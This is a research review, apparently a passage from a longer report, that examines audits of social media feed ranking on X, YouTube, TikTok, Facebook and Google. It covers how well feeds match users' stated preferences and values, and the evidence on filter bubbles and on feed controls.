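The sleep-reminder campaign increased viewing, so it would count as a success in an ordinary engagement test. The researchers had no data on how long people slept, how they felt the next day or whether they were glad to have stayed up, so they couldn't tell whether the extra viewing benefited users.

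## Audits comparing what feeds show with what users say they want

Platforms' own tests mostly measure engagement, so they can't show whether people wanted what they saw. Some audits instead record real users' feeds and ask the same users about their preferences or values. Two audits of X (formerly Twitter) found mismatches, both small on average, between what feeds showed and what users said they wanted or valued. In 2023, users wanted the political posts in their ranked feeds slightly less than those in a chronological feed. In 2024, the ranking tended to favour posts expressing values that users considered less important. Neither audit established the cause.

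### Two feeds for the same person

A paired audit helps to separate the effect of a platform's ranking from the effect of a person's choice of accounts to follow. It compares the person's ranked feed with a second set of posts, collected at about the same time, all from accounts they follow. If a quarter of the posts in the ranked feed are angry, and a fifth of those in the second set are too, the person's own choices explain most of the anger, and the platform's selection has added five percentage points. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences in age, politics and taste between participants largely cancel out.

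The researchers also need to know what the person wants. Someone who follows 500 accounts might want a feed that picks out the fiercest arguments, in which case the extra anger would be useful to them.

The recommender has some influence on the second set of posts too, because people often follow accounts they first found in a ranked feed. A user who found an angry commentator that way last year will now see the commentator in both feeds. Comparing the two feeds therefore understates the recommender's long-term influence.

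### Twitter in February 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

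For each tweet, participants said how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether it was about a political or social issue. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The researchers scored a "no" as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as +1.

| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|
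| Anger expressed by the author | +0.19 on a five-step scale | +0.47 |
| Partisanship (0 = moderate, 2 = far left or far right) | +0.05 | +0.24 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | +3.1 percentage points | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.065 | −0.18 |

Hostile tweets made up 8.5% of the chronological feeds and 11.6% of the ranked ones, or about one extra hostile tweet in every 32. The difference equals 0.24 SD because the SD here measures how much users' averages differ, and an average over ten tweets varies much less than a single tweet does. These SD figures therefore aren't directly comparable with effects on people's attitudes.

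Participants liked Twitter's ranked feed slightly better overall than the chronological feed, but liked its political tweets less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted to see.

The 0.065 fall in stated preference was modest, equivalent to 65 of every 1,000 political tweets moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Political tweets in the ranked feed still averaged 0.465, which would mean 73% "yes" and 27% "no" if nobody had answered "indifferent". The audit therefore shows that users wanted the ranked feed's political tweets somewhat less than those in the chronological feed, but it does not show that most of the ranked ones were unwelcome.

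Readers reported more anger after reading the ranked tweets (0.27 SD), but also slightly more happiness (0.12 SD). They felt worse about the opposing political side (−0.17 SD), although reactions to tweets they had just read may not last.

These results combine the effects of ranking tweets and of including strangers' tweets, which appeared only in the ranked feed. A feed that ranked only followed accounts might have produced smaller or larger gaps. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's regular American users, with 56% calling themselves Democrats, compared with 43% in a 2020 national survey. People who must rate every tweet also read more carefully than people who scroll. Relying on participants to judge the tweets' emotions and politics matters less than it might seem, because the results were similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 judge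 them instead.

### The same tweets ranked by stated preference

The researchers also used the ratings to build an alternative feed for each participant. They kept the ten tweets with the highest stated preference from the roughly 20 the participant had rated, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan, less hostile and happier than Twitter's ranked feed.

The alternative feed also had a drawback. Almost all of the fall in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. It did not make readers feel better about either side than Twitter's feed did.

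Ties are common because there are only three possible answers. If someone wants 14 of 20 tweets, for example, the computer must still choose ten of those 14. When the researchers changed the rule to break ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far fewer hostile tweets, and readers saw no more material from their own side than in the ordinary feeds. It seems that many people will accept civil posts in place of hostile ones if they want both.

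It is unclear how ranking by stated preference would perform across a whole platform. The researchers had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, about half of them already selected by Twitter's ranking, whereas a platform could search for polite posts by the reader's opponents. Ranking by stated preference also does not always favour people's own group. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which it reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement.

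### Values in X's feed in autumn 2024

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their principles rather than about individual posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed.

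A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then tested which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed. For example, if the feed included 30 of 100 available posts expressing tradition and 20 of 100 expressing caring, it would be amplifying tradition relative to caring. Because the 19 values overlap, the researchers first condensed them into four composite scores, which kept 90% of the variation. They used a regression to estimate how each score was related to amplification, and from this calculated a coefficient for each value. They separately calculated coefficients for Schwartz's four broad groups.

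| Group of values | Examples | Amplification coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, security, following rules | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, concern for everyone, protecting nature | −0.054 |

To measure alignment, the researchers compared the order in which each person ranked the 19 values with the order of the amplification coefficients. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other:

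ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. For example, X amplified four of the values in the order rule-following, tradition, nature, caring. If a user ranks caring first and the other three in the same order, the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, so ρ is 1 − 72/60, or −0.2.

The average correlation across participants was −0.150 (margin of error −0.169 to −0.132), a weak mismatch and slightly milder than in this example. The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of +0.302 with users' values. People had thus chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but X's selection from those accounts weakly conflicted with those values.

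The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). A second, preregistered study again found a clear gap between the parties, with figures of −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The evidence for a mismatch is therefore fairly strong for Democrats and weak for Republicans.

The calculation appears to compare each participant's values with a single list of coefficients estimated from the whole sample. If so, the result means that X tended to amplify values that participants ranked low, but not that it chose posts to clash with each individual's values. The party gap could then arise even if X treated Democrats' and Republicans' posts identically, because Democrats put less weight on the values X amplified for everyone.

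### Do people engage more with posts they disagree with?

Press accounts of the audit differ on this point. Stanford HAI wrote that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* described engagement similarly. 404 Media reported that people mostly liked and reposted, and quoted Epstein as saying the mismatch was in replies.

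The paper's figures support the narrower account. The researchers recorded participants' likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours and calculated how well the values associated with each action matched the participants' own.

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Likes | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Replies | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well in both parties. Replies matched them less well, and the correlation between replies and values was negative only for Democrats. So the audit doesn't show that people generally engage more with posts that conflict with their values.

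Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions but could still have strongly influenced the ranking, because Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the combined score at that ratio, and about 42% at the ten-to-one ratio in X's August 2026 code. As the earlier scoring example showed, a heavy reply weight can put an irritating post above one the user would like.

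Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, X learns to show them more such posts, and they reply again. The evidence is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 interactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, the reply figures are based on about 65 interactions.

The size of the effect also fits this explanation poorly. If X had simply copied Democrats' replies, its selection should have correlated with their values at about −0.07, but the measured correlation was −0.229. The loop might have magnified a small initial mismatch, or the small number of replies might have made the correlation between replies and values look weaker than it was.

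Another possibility is that X's recommendations reflected other people's engagement. Posts that attracted many likes, reposts and replies across the platform suited Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A recommender that favours popular posts, or posts that similar users engaged with, could therefore serve Democrats worse even if they never replied to anything. The researchers didn't record how long people lingered on posts, so they couldn't test whether X was wrongly treating long viewing times, as well as replies, as signs of interest.

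X could distinguish between these explanations by lowering the weight of replies for a random group of Democrats and checking whether their feeds then matched their values better. If nothing changed, the reply loop could not be the main cause.

Interviews offer some support for the idea that platforms misread engagement. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, young people described commenting on posts out of concern, disagreement or a wish to support someone, and then getting more posts of the same kind. Their accounts show what users notice, but not what the recommender learned from a particular comment.

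### Values, interests and posts worth seeing

A post that doesn't match a user's values may still interest them. Someone who ranks tradition low may love videos about restoring old clocks, for example. Epstein and colleagues measured the values in posts, not whether participants wanted to see those posts. Milli and colleagues asked about this directly, so their audit is better evidence on unwanted items, although it is older.

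The 2024 audit also provides little evidence about strangers' posts, because it measures amplification only for posts from followed accounts, which can be a small part of the feed. *Twitter thoughts for you* (2026) quotes the researcher Jonathan Stray as finding in February 2026 that followed accounts supplied 16% of the posts in Stray's own For You feed. For two other people, the shares were 5% and 11%.

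People may also benefit from posts they dislike. A voter might find an opposing candidate's speech unpleasant but still want to know what the candidate said. Asking users about one post at a time can miss this, since someone might reject each of ten political posts but still want some politics in their feed. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around users' values could create "value echo chambers", although many people might choose variety if they stopped to think about it. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, have built controls that let users re-rank a feed by values they choose.

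### X's response

X did not reply to 404 Media's request for comment. The closest thing to a response was an 18 August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, which credited the boost for friends' posts with reducing ragebait. Bier accepted that angry replies had led people to see more such posts, but wrote "This is no longer true".

Bier gave a different reason for the boost when X introduced it in July. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, reported on 13 July that X was prioritising posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. In a post quoted in *Twitter thoughts for you*, Bier said that the system had lacked data on who was mutual, so friends appeared less often in people's replies, and the replies felt "more like a battleground" full of strangers.

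In April, the blogger found that 27% of the posts in their own For You feed came from accounts they followed. After the July change, 37% of the first 300 items did. These figures come from one person's feed, and other changes to the system may have contributed to the increase.

More posts from friends should mean fewer provocations by strangers, but the boost applies to any predicted reply to a friend's post, including an angry reply. Under the weights in the August code, an 8% chance of a reply adds 1.6 to the score of a mutual follower's post and 0.4 to that of a stranger's, before any reduction applied to strangers' posts. A friend's furious thread about a football club would therefore rank higher than before.

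X has since worked on other signs of hostility. In early December 2026, Mick found a rule in the published code that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, for example when they get more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this pattern "negativity", but the rule was switched off. Since August, X has raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested", but it has raised the weight of a like by a larger proportion, so the penalty now equals about 79 likes, down from 86.

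## Measurements of filter bubbles and exposure diversity on real platforms

The audits of X tested whether feeds matched what users wanted, but a feed can do that perfectly and still be narrow, which is the concern with filter bubbles. Studies of Facebook, Google Search and YouTube that separated the effects of personalisation from those of users' own choices generally found that users' choices narrowed their political news at least as much as personalisation did. On TikTok, where users choose less of what they see, the results depend heavily on the topic and the date.

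### Three kinds of variety

Topic diversity is the range of subjects in a feed, source diversity is the range of accounts or outlets, and viewpoint diversity is the range of opinions. Researchers can measure all three with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of items in category i. H is zero if all items are in the same category, and highest if they are spread evenly across the categories.

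Suppose two feeds each show ten political items. Feed A has seven on taxes and one each on health, schools and climate, from ten different outlets, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Feed B has two items each on taxes, health, schools, climate and immigration, but two left-leaning outlets supply five each. The topic entropy of feed A is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 1.36.

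| Entropy by | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1.36 | 2.32 |
| Source | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| Viewpoint | 1.00 | 0 |

Feed B covers a wider variety of topics but is completely one-sided. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common topics that would be just as varied, which is 2.6 for feed A and five for feed B.

Entropy depends on the categories a researcher chooses. Two different feeds would both have a topic entropy of zero if the researcher put all their items under "politics". Entropy also doesn't measure political direction, so a feed with nine left-leaning items and one right-leaning item scores the same as a feed with nine right-leaning items and one left-leaning item. Political studies therefore often use an average slant, for example from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. But a feed split evenly between the two extremes has an average slant of zero,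 the same as a feed that contains only recipes.

### Separating the software's selection from the user's

Political stories pass through several filters before a person reads them. Friends or followed accounts supply some stories, the software selects which of them to display, and the person opens a few. Researchers can distinguish these stages only if their data cover more than one.

| Data | What they record | Main weakness |
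|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | What a platform showed people and what they opened | Outsiders rarely get access |
| Browsing records | Real people's visits to many sites, and sometimes the recommendations they saw | They usually miss phone apps |
| Automated accounts | What a recommender shows an account with a known history | The account has no interests of its own |
| Donated data | Users' own histories, including from phone apps | Few people volunteer, and they may be unusual |

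The classic study of platform logs is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, by the Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015). It covered 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. If liberals had received news from randomly chosen users, about 45% of it would have been conservative, but only 24% of the news their friends shared was. Facebook's ranking then made liberals about 8% less likely to see conservative stories relative to like-minded ones, which would reduce 24% to roughly 22%, and their own choices about what to click reduced the relative likelihood by another 6%.

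Opposing stories would have made up about 40% of what conservatives saw with random sharing, but made up 35% of what their friends shared. Ranking reduced conservatives' relative likelihood of seeing opposing stories by 5%, and their own choices reduced their relative likelihood of clicking on them by 17%. Choice of friends was by far the strongest filter for liberals, while friends and clicks had effects of similar size for conservatives. Ranking had a small effect on both groups.

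People who state their politics on a profile may not resemble other users. The study also describes a feed that no longer exists. Friends now supply less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's main feed, according to evidence in the Meta antitrust case. Users' choice of friends, the filter that mattered most for liberals in 2015, therefore has much less influence, and the software now selects from a far larger pool of posts.

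Google Search gives users more control than a feed does, because they type the query. Robertson and colleagues (2023) recorded the results that Google displayed to Americans during the 2018 and 2020 election seasons, as well as the links they followed. News from people's own political side and from unreliable sites made up a larger share of what they visited than of what Google showed them. However, the results shown can also reflect users' political choices, because one person may search for "border crisis" and another for "refugee rights".

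Two older European studies of news personalisation also found little narrowing. Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, gave automated accounts different interests and compared what Google News showed them. Personalisation made only small differences, although Google News favoured some outlets over others for everyone. Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, applied several recommendation methods to articles from a Dutch newspaper. The selections were about as diverse as the editors' own, and using readers' histories could increase topic variety. Comparing single sets of recommendations can't rule out the gradual narrowing that feedback-loop models predict, and a mainstream newspaper's recommender has no extreme material to choose from.

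### The YouTube "rabbit hole"

Critics have accused YouTube of leading people down a "rabbit hole" of recommendations for increasingly extreme videos. The company changed its recommender in 2019 and later claimed to have halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation that it recommended.

Much of the early research couldn't test claims about filter bubbles well. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* notes that most studies ignored personalisation. They often started from a chosen video and followed recommendations at random, which real viewers don't do.

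*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used automated accounts with political leanings. As the accounts followed a trail of recommendations, the average slant of the suggested videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very right-wing accounts, on a scale from −1 to +1. Both groups received one-sided recommendations from the start, but these became only slightly more extreme.

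In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations shown beside them. They used experts' lists to label 322 channels "alternative", meaning that the channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and 290 "extremist", such as those of white supremacists.

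Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% anything from an extremist one. Most of these viewers watched very little. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% for 80% of the time on extremist ones. In this sample, 0.6% is about seven people, too few to show much about how heavy viewers of extremist videos differ from each other.

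Chen and colleagues then counted possible rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
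| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Such events made up one visit in 10,000, but they happened to about 3% of participants within a few months. YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States, so the same share would be more than seven million people. But watching one such video is weak evidence of radicalisation, and most of these viewers didn't go on to watch much more. People who watched at least one but didn't subscribe to any alternative channel spent an average of 0.2 minutes a week on such videos.

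Viewers' own choices explain much of the rest. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85%. About half of the views of each kind began on another website, such as a search engine or social network, which is not far above the 41% for ordinary videos.

The recommender still helped supply these viewers with alternative videos, which made up 48% of the recommendations beside other alternative videos but were very rare beside ordinary ones. The study also can't show whether subscribers first found the channels through earlier recommendations. Given the study's limits, Chen and colleagues treat their count of rabbit holes as a minimum.

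### What the same viewer would have seen

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories to estimate what those people would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube, which browsing records can't show. The histories came from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded from October 2021 to December 2022.

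In each test, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same evidence about each. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The other three followed recommendations by fixed rules: always the top suggestion beside the video, a random suggestion from beside the video, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

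effect of the person's choices = average slant of the person's videos − average slant of the recommended path

For example, if a person's next videos had an average slant of +0.20 and the recommended path averaged +0.08, the person's own choices would account for the extra 0.12.

The researchers ran the test on 125 histories, of which 93 contained substantial far-right viewing. Only about 1% of the panel's histories did, so a random sample would have included almost none. The accounts that followed recommendations generally watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers, but each far-right video in the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003. Thirty such videos would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of videos' slant (0.08). A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

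These results are strong evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing heavy partisan viewers to further extremes in early 2023, but they don't show that it offered a balance of views. A recommender can lower the average political slant of its recommendations by replacing political videos with nearly neutral ones, such as music videos, without showing more opposing politics. As with subscriptions, some of what the calculation counts as personal choice may reflect the recommender's earlier influence.

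A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapt when a user's interests change. Accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to a centrist's viewing pattern. After 30 to 40 centrist videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the suggestions beside each video, regardless of the length of the earlier history. On the homepage, a small share remained even after 90 centrist videos, and the slant fell more slowly for accounts with longer histories. A person who has lost interest in a subject may therefore still see it on the homepage because of their old viewing history.

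The accounts watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to viewing at a normal pace. The panel covered only desktop computers, so neither this study nor Chen and colleagues' study shows what people watched in YouTube's phone app.

### TikTok's narrow and changing feeds

Browser extensions are even less useful for TikTok, because most people watch it on a phone. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) summarises two studies that used other methods. The first used data donated by 347 users, whose feeds narrowed quickly as they used the app, especially after they liked videos or followed accounts. The second, an audit called ClipMind (2025), found that TikTok showed more and more similar videos to accounts with broad interests such as food or beauty. Both findings fit the idea of a filter bubble, but in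 the donated data the people who liked the most videos may also have had the narrowest tastes.

Automated accounts avoid that problem because researchers control what the accounts like. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 of them with American IP addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each video matched an account's assigned interest. The account watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. Each account ran for about an hour a day.

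The first 32 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on a divisive topic: climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory or US politics. Videos matching their interests soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the divisive topic after three days made almost no difference. The feeds had become very narrow in topic but not politically one-sided, because they contained hardly any politics.

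Another 32 accounts started with only the divisive topic, although they still liked any cooking videos they came across. Over 15 days, the eight accounts that started with climate change saw six videos about it in total. The totals were 126 for vaccines, 735 for the flat earth and 5,117 for US politics. Cooking eventually dominated the feeds of every group except the politics group, where politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout.

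Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They note that hashtags about vaccines and US politics are similarly popular, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. But hashtag counts don't measure how many new, appealing videos were available on each subject. The accounts also responded to vaccine and cooking videos in exactly the same way, which gave TikTok no sign of a stronger interest in vaccines. A person who wanted climate news and skipped the recipes might have kept getting climate news.

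The accounts interested in politics also give a rare estimate of how much off-interest material TikTok shows. After the first day, about 10–20% of their videos usually matched neither politics nor cooking. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, this share temporarily rose to about 80%. This looks like deliberate exploration, but an outside audit can't confirm that.

### Which political side TikTok favours

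Recent audits of TikTok found political skews in opposite directions. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created new accounts every week from late April to early November 2024. Each account watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on its first day, then whatever TikTok recommended for the next six days, so later differences didn't come from the account's own choices.

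Republican and Democratic accounts both mostly received partisan videos that suited their side. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more of these than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side (both figures appear to be percentage points). Attacks on Democrats made up 14.2% of the videos shown to Democratic accounts, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the other side were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

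The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would show if it relied only on visible measures of popularity, such as likes, comments and follower counts. None produced a skew as large as the real one. This doesn't establish deliberate bias, because TikTok also uses data that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch. The researchers' own account of the project, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, adds that the Republican channels used for training were more often independent creators, while the Democratic ones were more often officeholders. TikTok may have learned that accounts trained on Republican channels liked lively commentary and those trained on Democratic channels liked official statements, and commentary may be easier to find.

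By January 2026 the skew seemed to have reversed. Pecher and colleagues gave four accounts equal numbers of left- and right-leaning political videos, and the accounts then liked both kinds. The balance of their recommendations moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, on a scale where −1 means that everything opposes right-wing politics. If the scale is a simple difference between shares, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the political videos recommended. The test covered only four accounts over nine days, so the result could reflect that month's news. Accounts trained on videos from one side mostly kept getting videos from that side, as in 2024.

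Skews also differ between platforms. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an earlier audit by the team that studied the 2024 election, used 360 automated accounts and found a left-leaning skew. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* cites a six-week audit of X by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), which found that left- and right-leaning accounts both saw mostly their own side. A skew measured on one platform at one time is therefore poor evidence about feeds in general.

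TikTok's closed app limits all of this work. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their accounts on 21 phones, resetting each one weekly. Only 323 of 567 attempts produced usable data, partly because TikTok identified some accounts as automated. Stronger detection ended the study after 11 November 2024. Each account lasted a week, so the results show how TikTok treats new users, not people who have used it daily for years.

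### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Someone who turned to systematic reviews for a verdict could find one that says filter bubbles exist and another that says it depends on how researchers look. Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 34 articles and confidently concluded that recommenders create filter bubbles. But their own table shows that 27 of the articles assumed this instead of testing it. Of the six that did test it, four found a filter bubble and two didn't. (The text of the review gives slightly different counts.)

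The selection of articles favoured this outcome, because the review included papers that proposed a remedy for filter bubbles, and engineers who design a remedy usually take the problem for granted. One of the two negative studies was of an online music service, where people who followed recommendations bought music more like everyone else's. This is evidence that personalisation doesn't split an audience into separate groups, but it could still narrow what each listener hears.

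Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles on social media in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. They classed 69 as supporting the idea, 34 as mixed and 25 as giving it little or no support. Studies that mapped who interacts with whom usually found echo chambers, whereas surveys about what people see often didn't.

Both kinds of study can be right about the same person. Suppose someone's feed contains six political posts from their own side and four from the other, and they repost three, all from their own side. A map of reposts would place them in a closed group, but a record of their feed would show that 40% of its political posts came from the other side. Most of the surveys also covered people's wider media use, including television and newspapers, so someone with a one-sided Facebook feed could still get varied news.

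The results also depend on which topics and users researchers study. Many of the interaction studies collected posts about elections or bitter disputes such as vaccination, and they often relied on the most active users. People who argue about vaccines online every day are more likely to belong to opposing camps than people who mostly share holiday photographs. So although supportive studies outnumber the others in Hartmann and colleagues' count, the count doesn't show how common echo chambers are.

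Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, analysed 40 studies in detail and found that researchers use the term for three different things:

- **Narrow exposure:** the recommender shows a limited range of items.
- **Narrow behaviour:** the user clicks on or watches a limited range.
- **Reinforced preferences:** the user comes to want a limited range, or becomes more certain of existing opinions.

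Narrow exposure, narrow behaviour and self-reinforcing preferences can each occur without the others. The TikTok accounts that were shown almost nothing but cooking videos had narrow exposure, but they were run by software and had no preferences to reinforce. The people in Robertson and colleagues' study behaved more narrowly than Google's results required. Jiang and colleagues showed how preferences might reinforce themselves, but only with simulated users.

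Records of what people saw and did can't establish that their preferences or beliefs changed. Chen and colleagues came closer than most, because they surveyed many of their participants in 2018, two years before recording their viewing. Those who expressed more hostility towards women in 2018 spent more time on alternative and extremist channels in 2020. Their hostility came before the recorded viewing, but they may have watched similar videos before 2018. To find out whether recommendations change opinions, researchers have to vary what people see and question them afterwards, as *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did with YouTube videos.

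## What users report, and whether feed controls work

More Americans say they prefer chronological feeds than algorithmic ones, although the heaviest social media users tend to prefer algorithmic feeds. People who dislike what a ranked feed shows them can tap "not interested", edit a list of topics or, on some services, describe the feed they want. Automated accounts that repeatedly pressed "not interested" removed most of the content on a topic from their feeds, but a large study of real YouTube users found much weaker effects.

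### Which kind of feed people prefer

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans polled preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian article apparently about the same poll, suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it.

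The figures also fit other explanations. People who dislike ranked feeds may use social media less, so fewer of them would be among the heaviest users. Age may matter too, since Sky TG24 reports that it is strongly linked to a preference for chronological order. If younger people use social media more and mind ranking less, heavy users will favour ranked feeds even if using them hasn't changed anyone's opinion.

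People's general preferences may also differ from their reactions to actual posts. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, for example, users liked their ranked feeds slightly better overall than chronological ones. People who tell a pollster they dislike algorithms may be thinking of their worst experiences or objecting to a company choosing for them, yet still enjoy most of what it picks.

### How people rate what they have just watched

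Asking people straight after a session relies less on memory. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, had 68 regular TikTok users browse their own feeds on a computer for ten minutes and rate the videos' quality from 1 to 7. Software had sorted videos into 100 clusters by content, so the researchers could compare the mix in each session with the mix in the person's viewing history. They used a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

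JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are cluster i's shares of the history and the session, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they share no clusters. For example, if someone's history is 80% cooking and 20% football, a session with 60% cooking and 40% football scores about 0.035.

People gave slightly higher ratings to sessions that differed more from their history. The slope was 0.033 (p = 0.02), which appears to mean that each extra rating point went with a 0.033 increase in that difference. Masood and colleagues concluded that novelty can improve people's experience.

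However, the correlation could arise even if nobody cared about novelty. Someone who enjoys the videos will watch more of each one and get through fewer in ten minutes. A smaller sample of videos usually differs more from a long history, so the most satisfied viewers could end up with the highest divergence. Sessions averaged only about 22 to 31 videos, so this is a real possibility. An experiment that randomly varied the number of unfamiliar videos would be better evidence.

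Each participant also had a session in which a browser extension secretly removed some videos at random. Removing 30% lowered the average engagement rating from 5.26 to 4.79 among 34 online participants, while removing 5% made no significant difference among 21 others. The researchers suspect that TikTok plans the order of videos, for example by keeping similar ones apart. If so, people's opinion of a video may depend partly on what came before it.

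### Why survey answers can mislead

Masood and colleagues also collected TikTok histories from 100 people. On a given day, people spent about half their viewing time on their top five clusters that day, out of 100. Over six months, the top five accounted for only 22%, because people's leading topics changed almost daily. Whether someone can truthfully call their feed narrow could therefore depend on whether they are thinking of one day or the past six months.

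Results also depend on how researchers define a mismatch between what people say they want and what they engage with. In Kim and colleagues' study of young adults, volunteers had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a mismatch if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none.

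The study doesn't show that nine in ten young people engage with news they don't want, although its recruitment figures imply that 34 of 38 eligible volunteers showed a gap. Participants divided ten coins among eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so someone who gave low-quality news one coin gave it close to an equal share. Tapping on one such post hardly contradicts that.

In the interviews that followed, 20 of the volunteers designed a feed for a fictional person from a pool of 15 posts. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by engagement than randomly generated feeds were. They also had about as wide a mix of political sources as the engagement ranking, so the participants' stated preferences didn't produce an echo chamber, at least when they were choosing for someone else.

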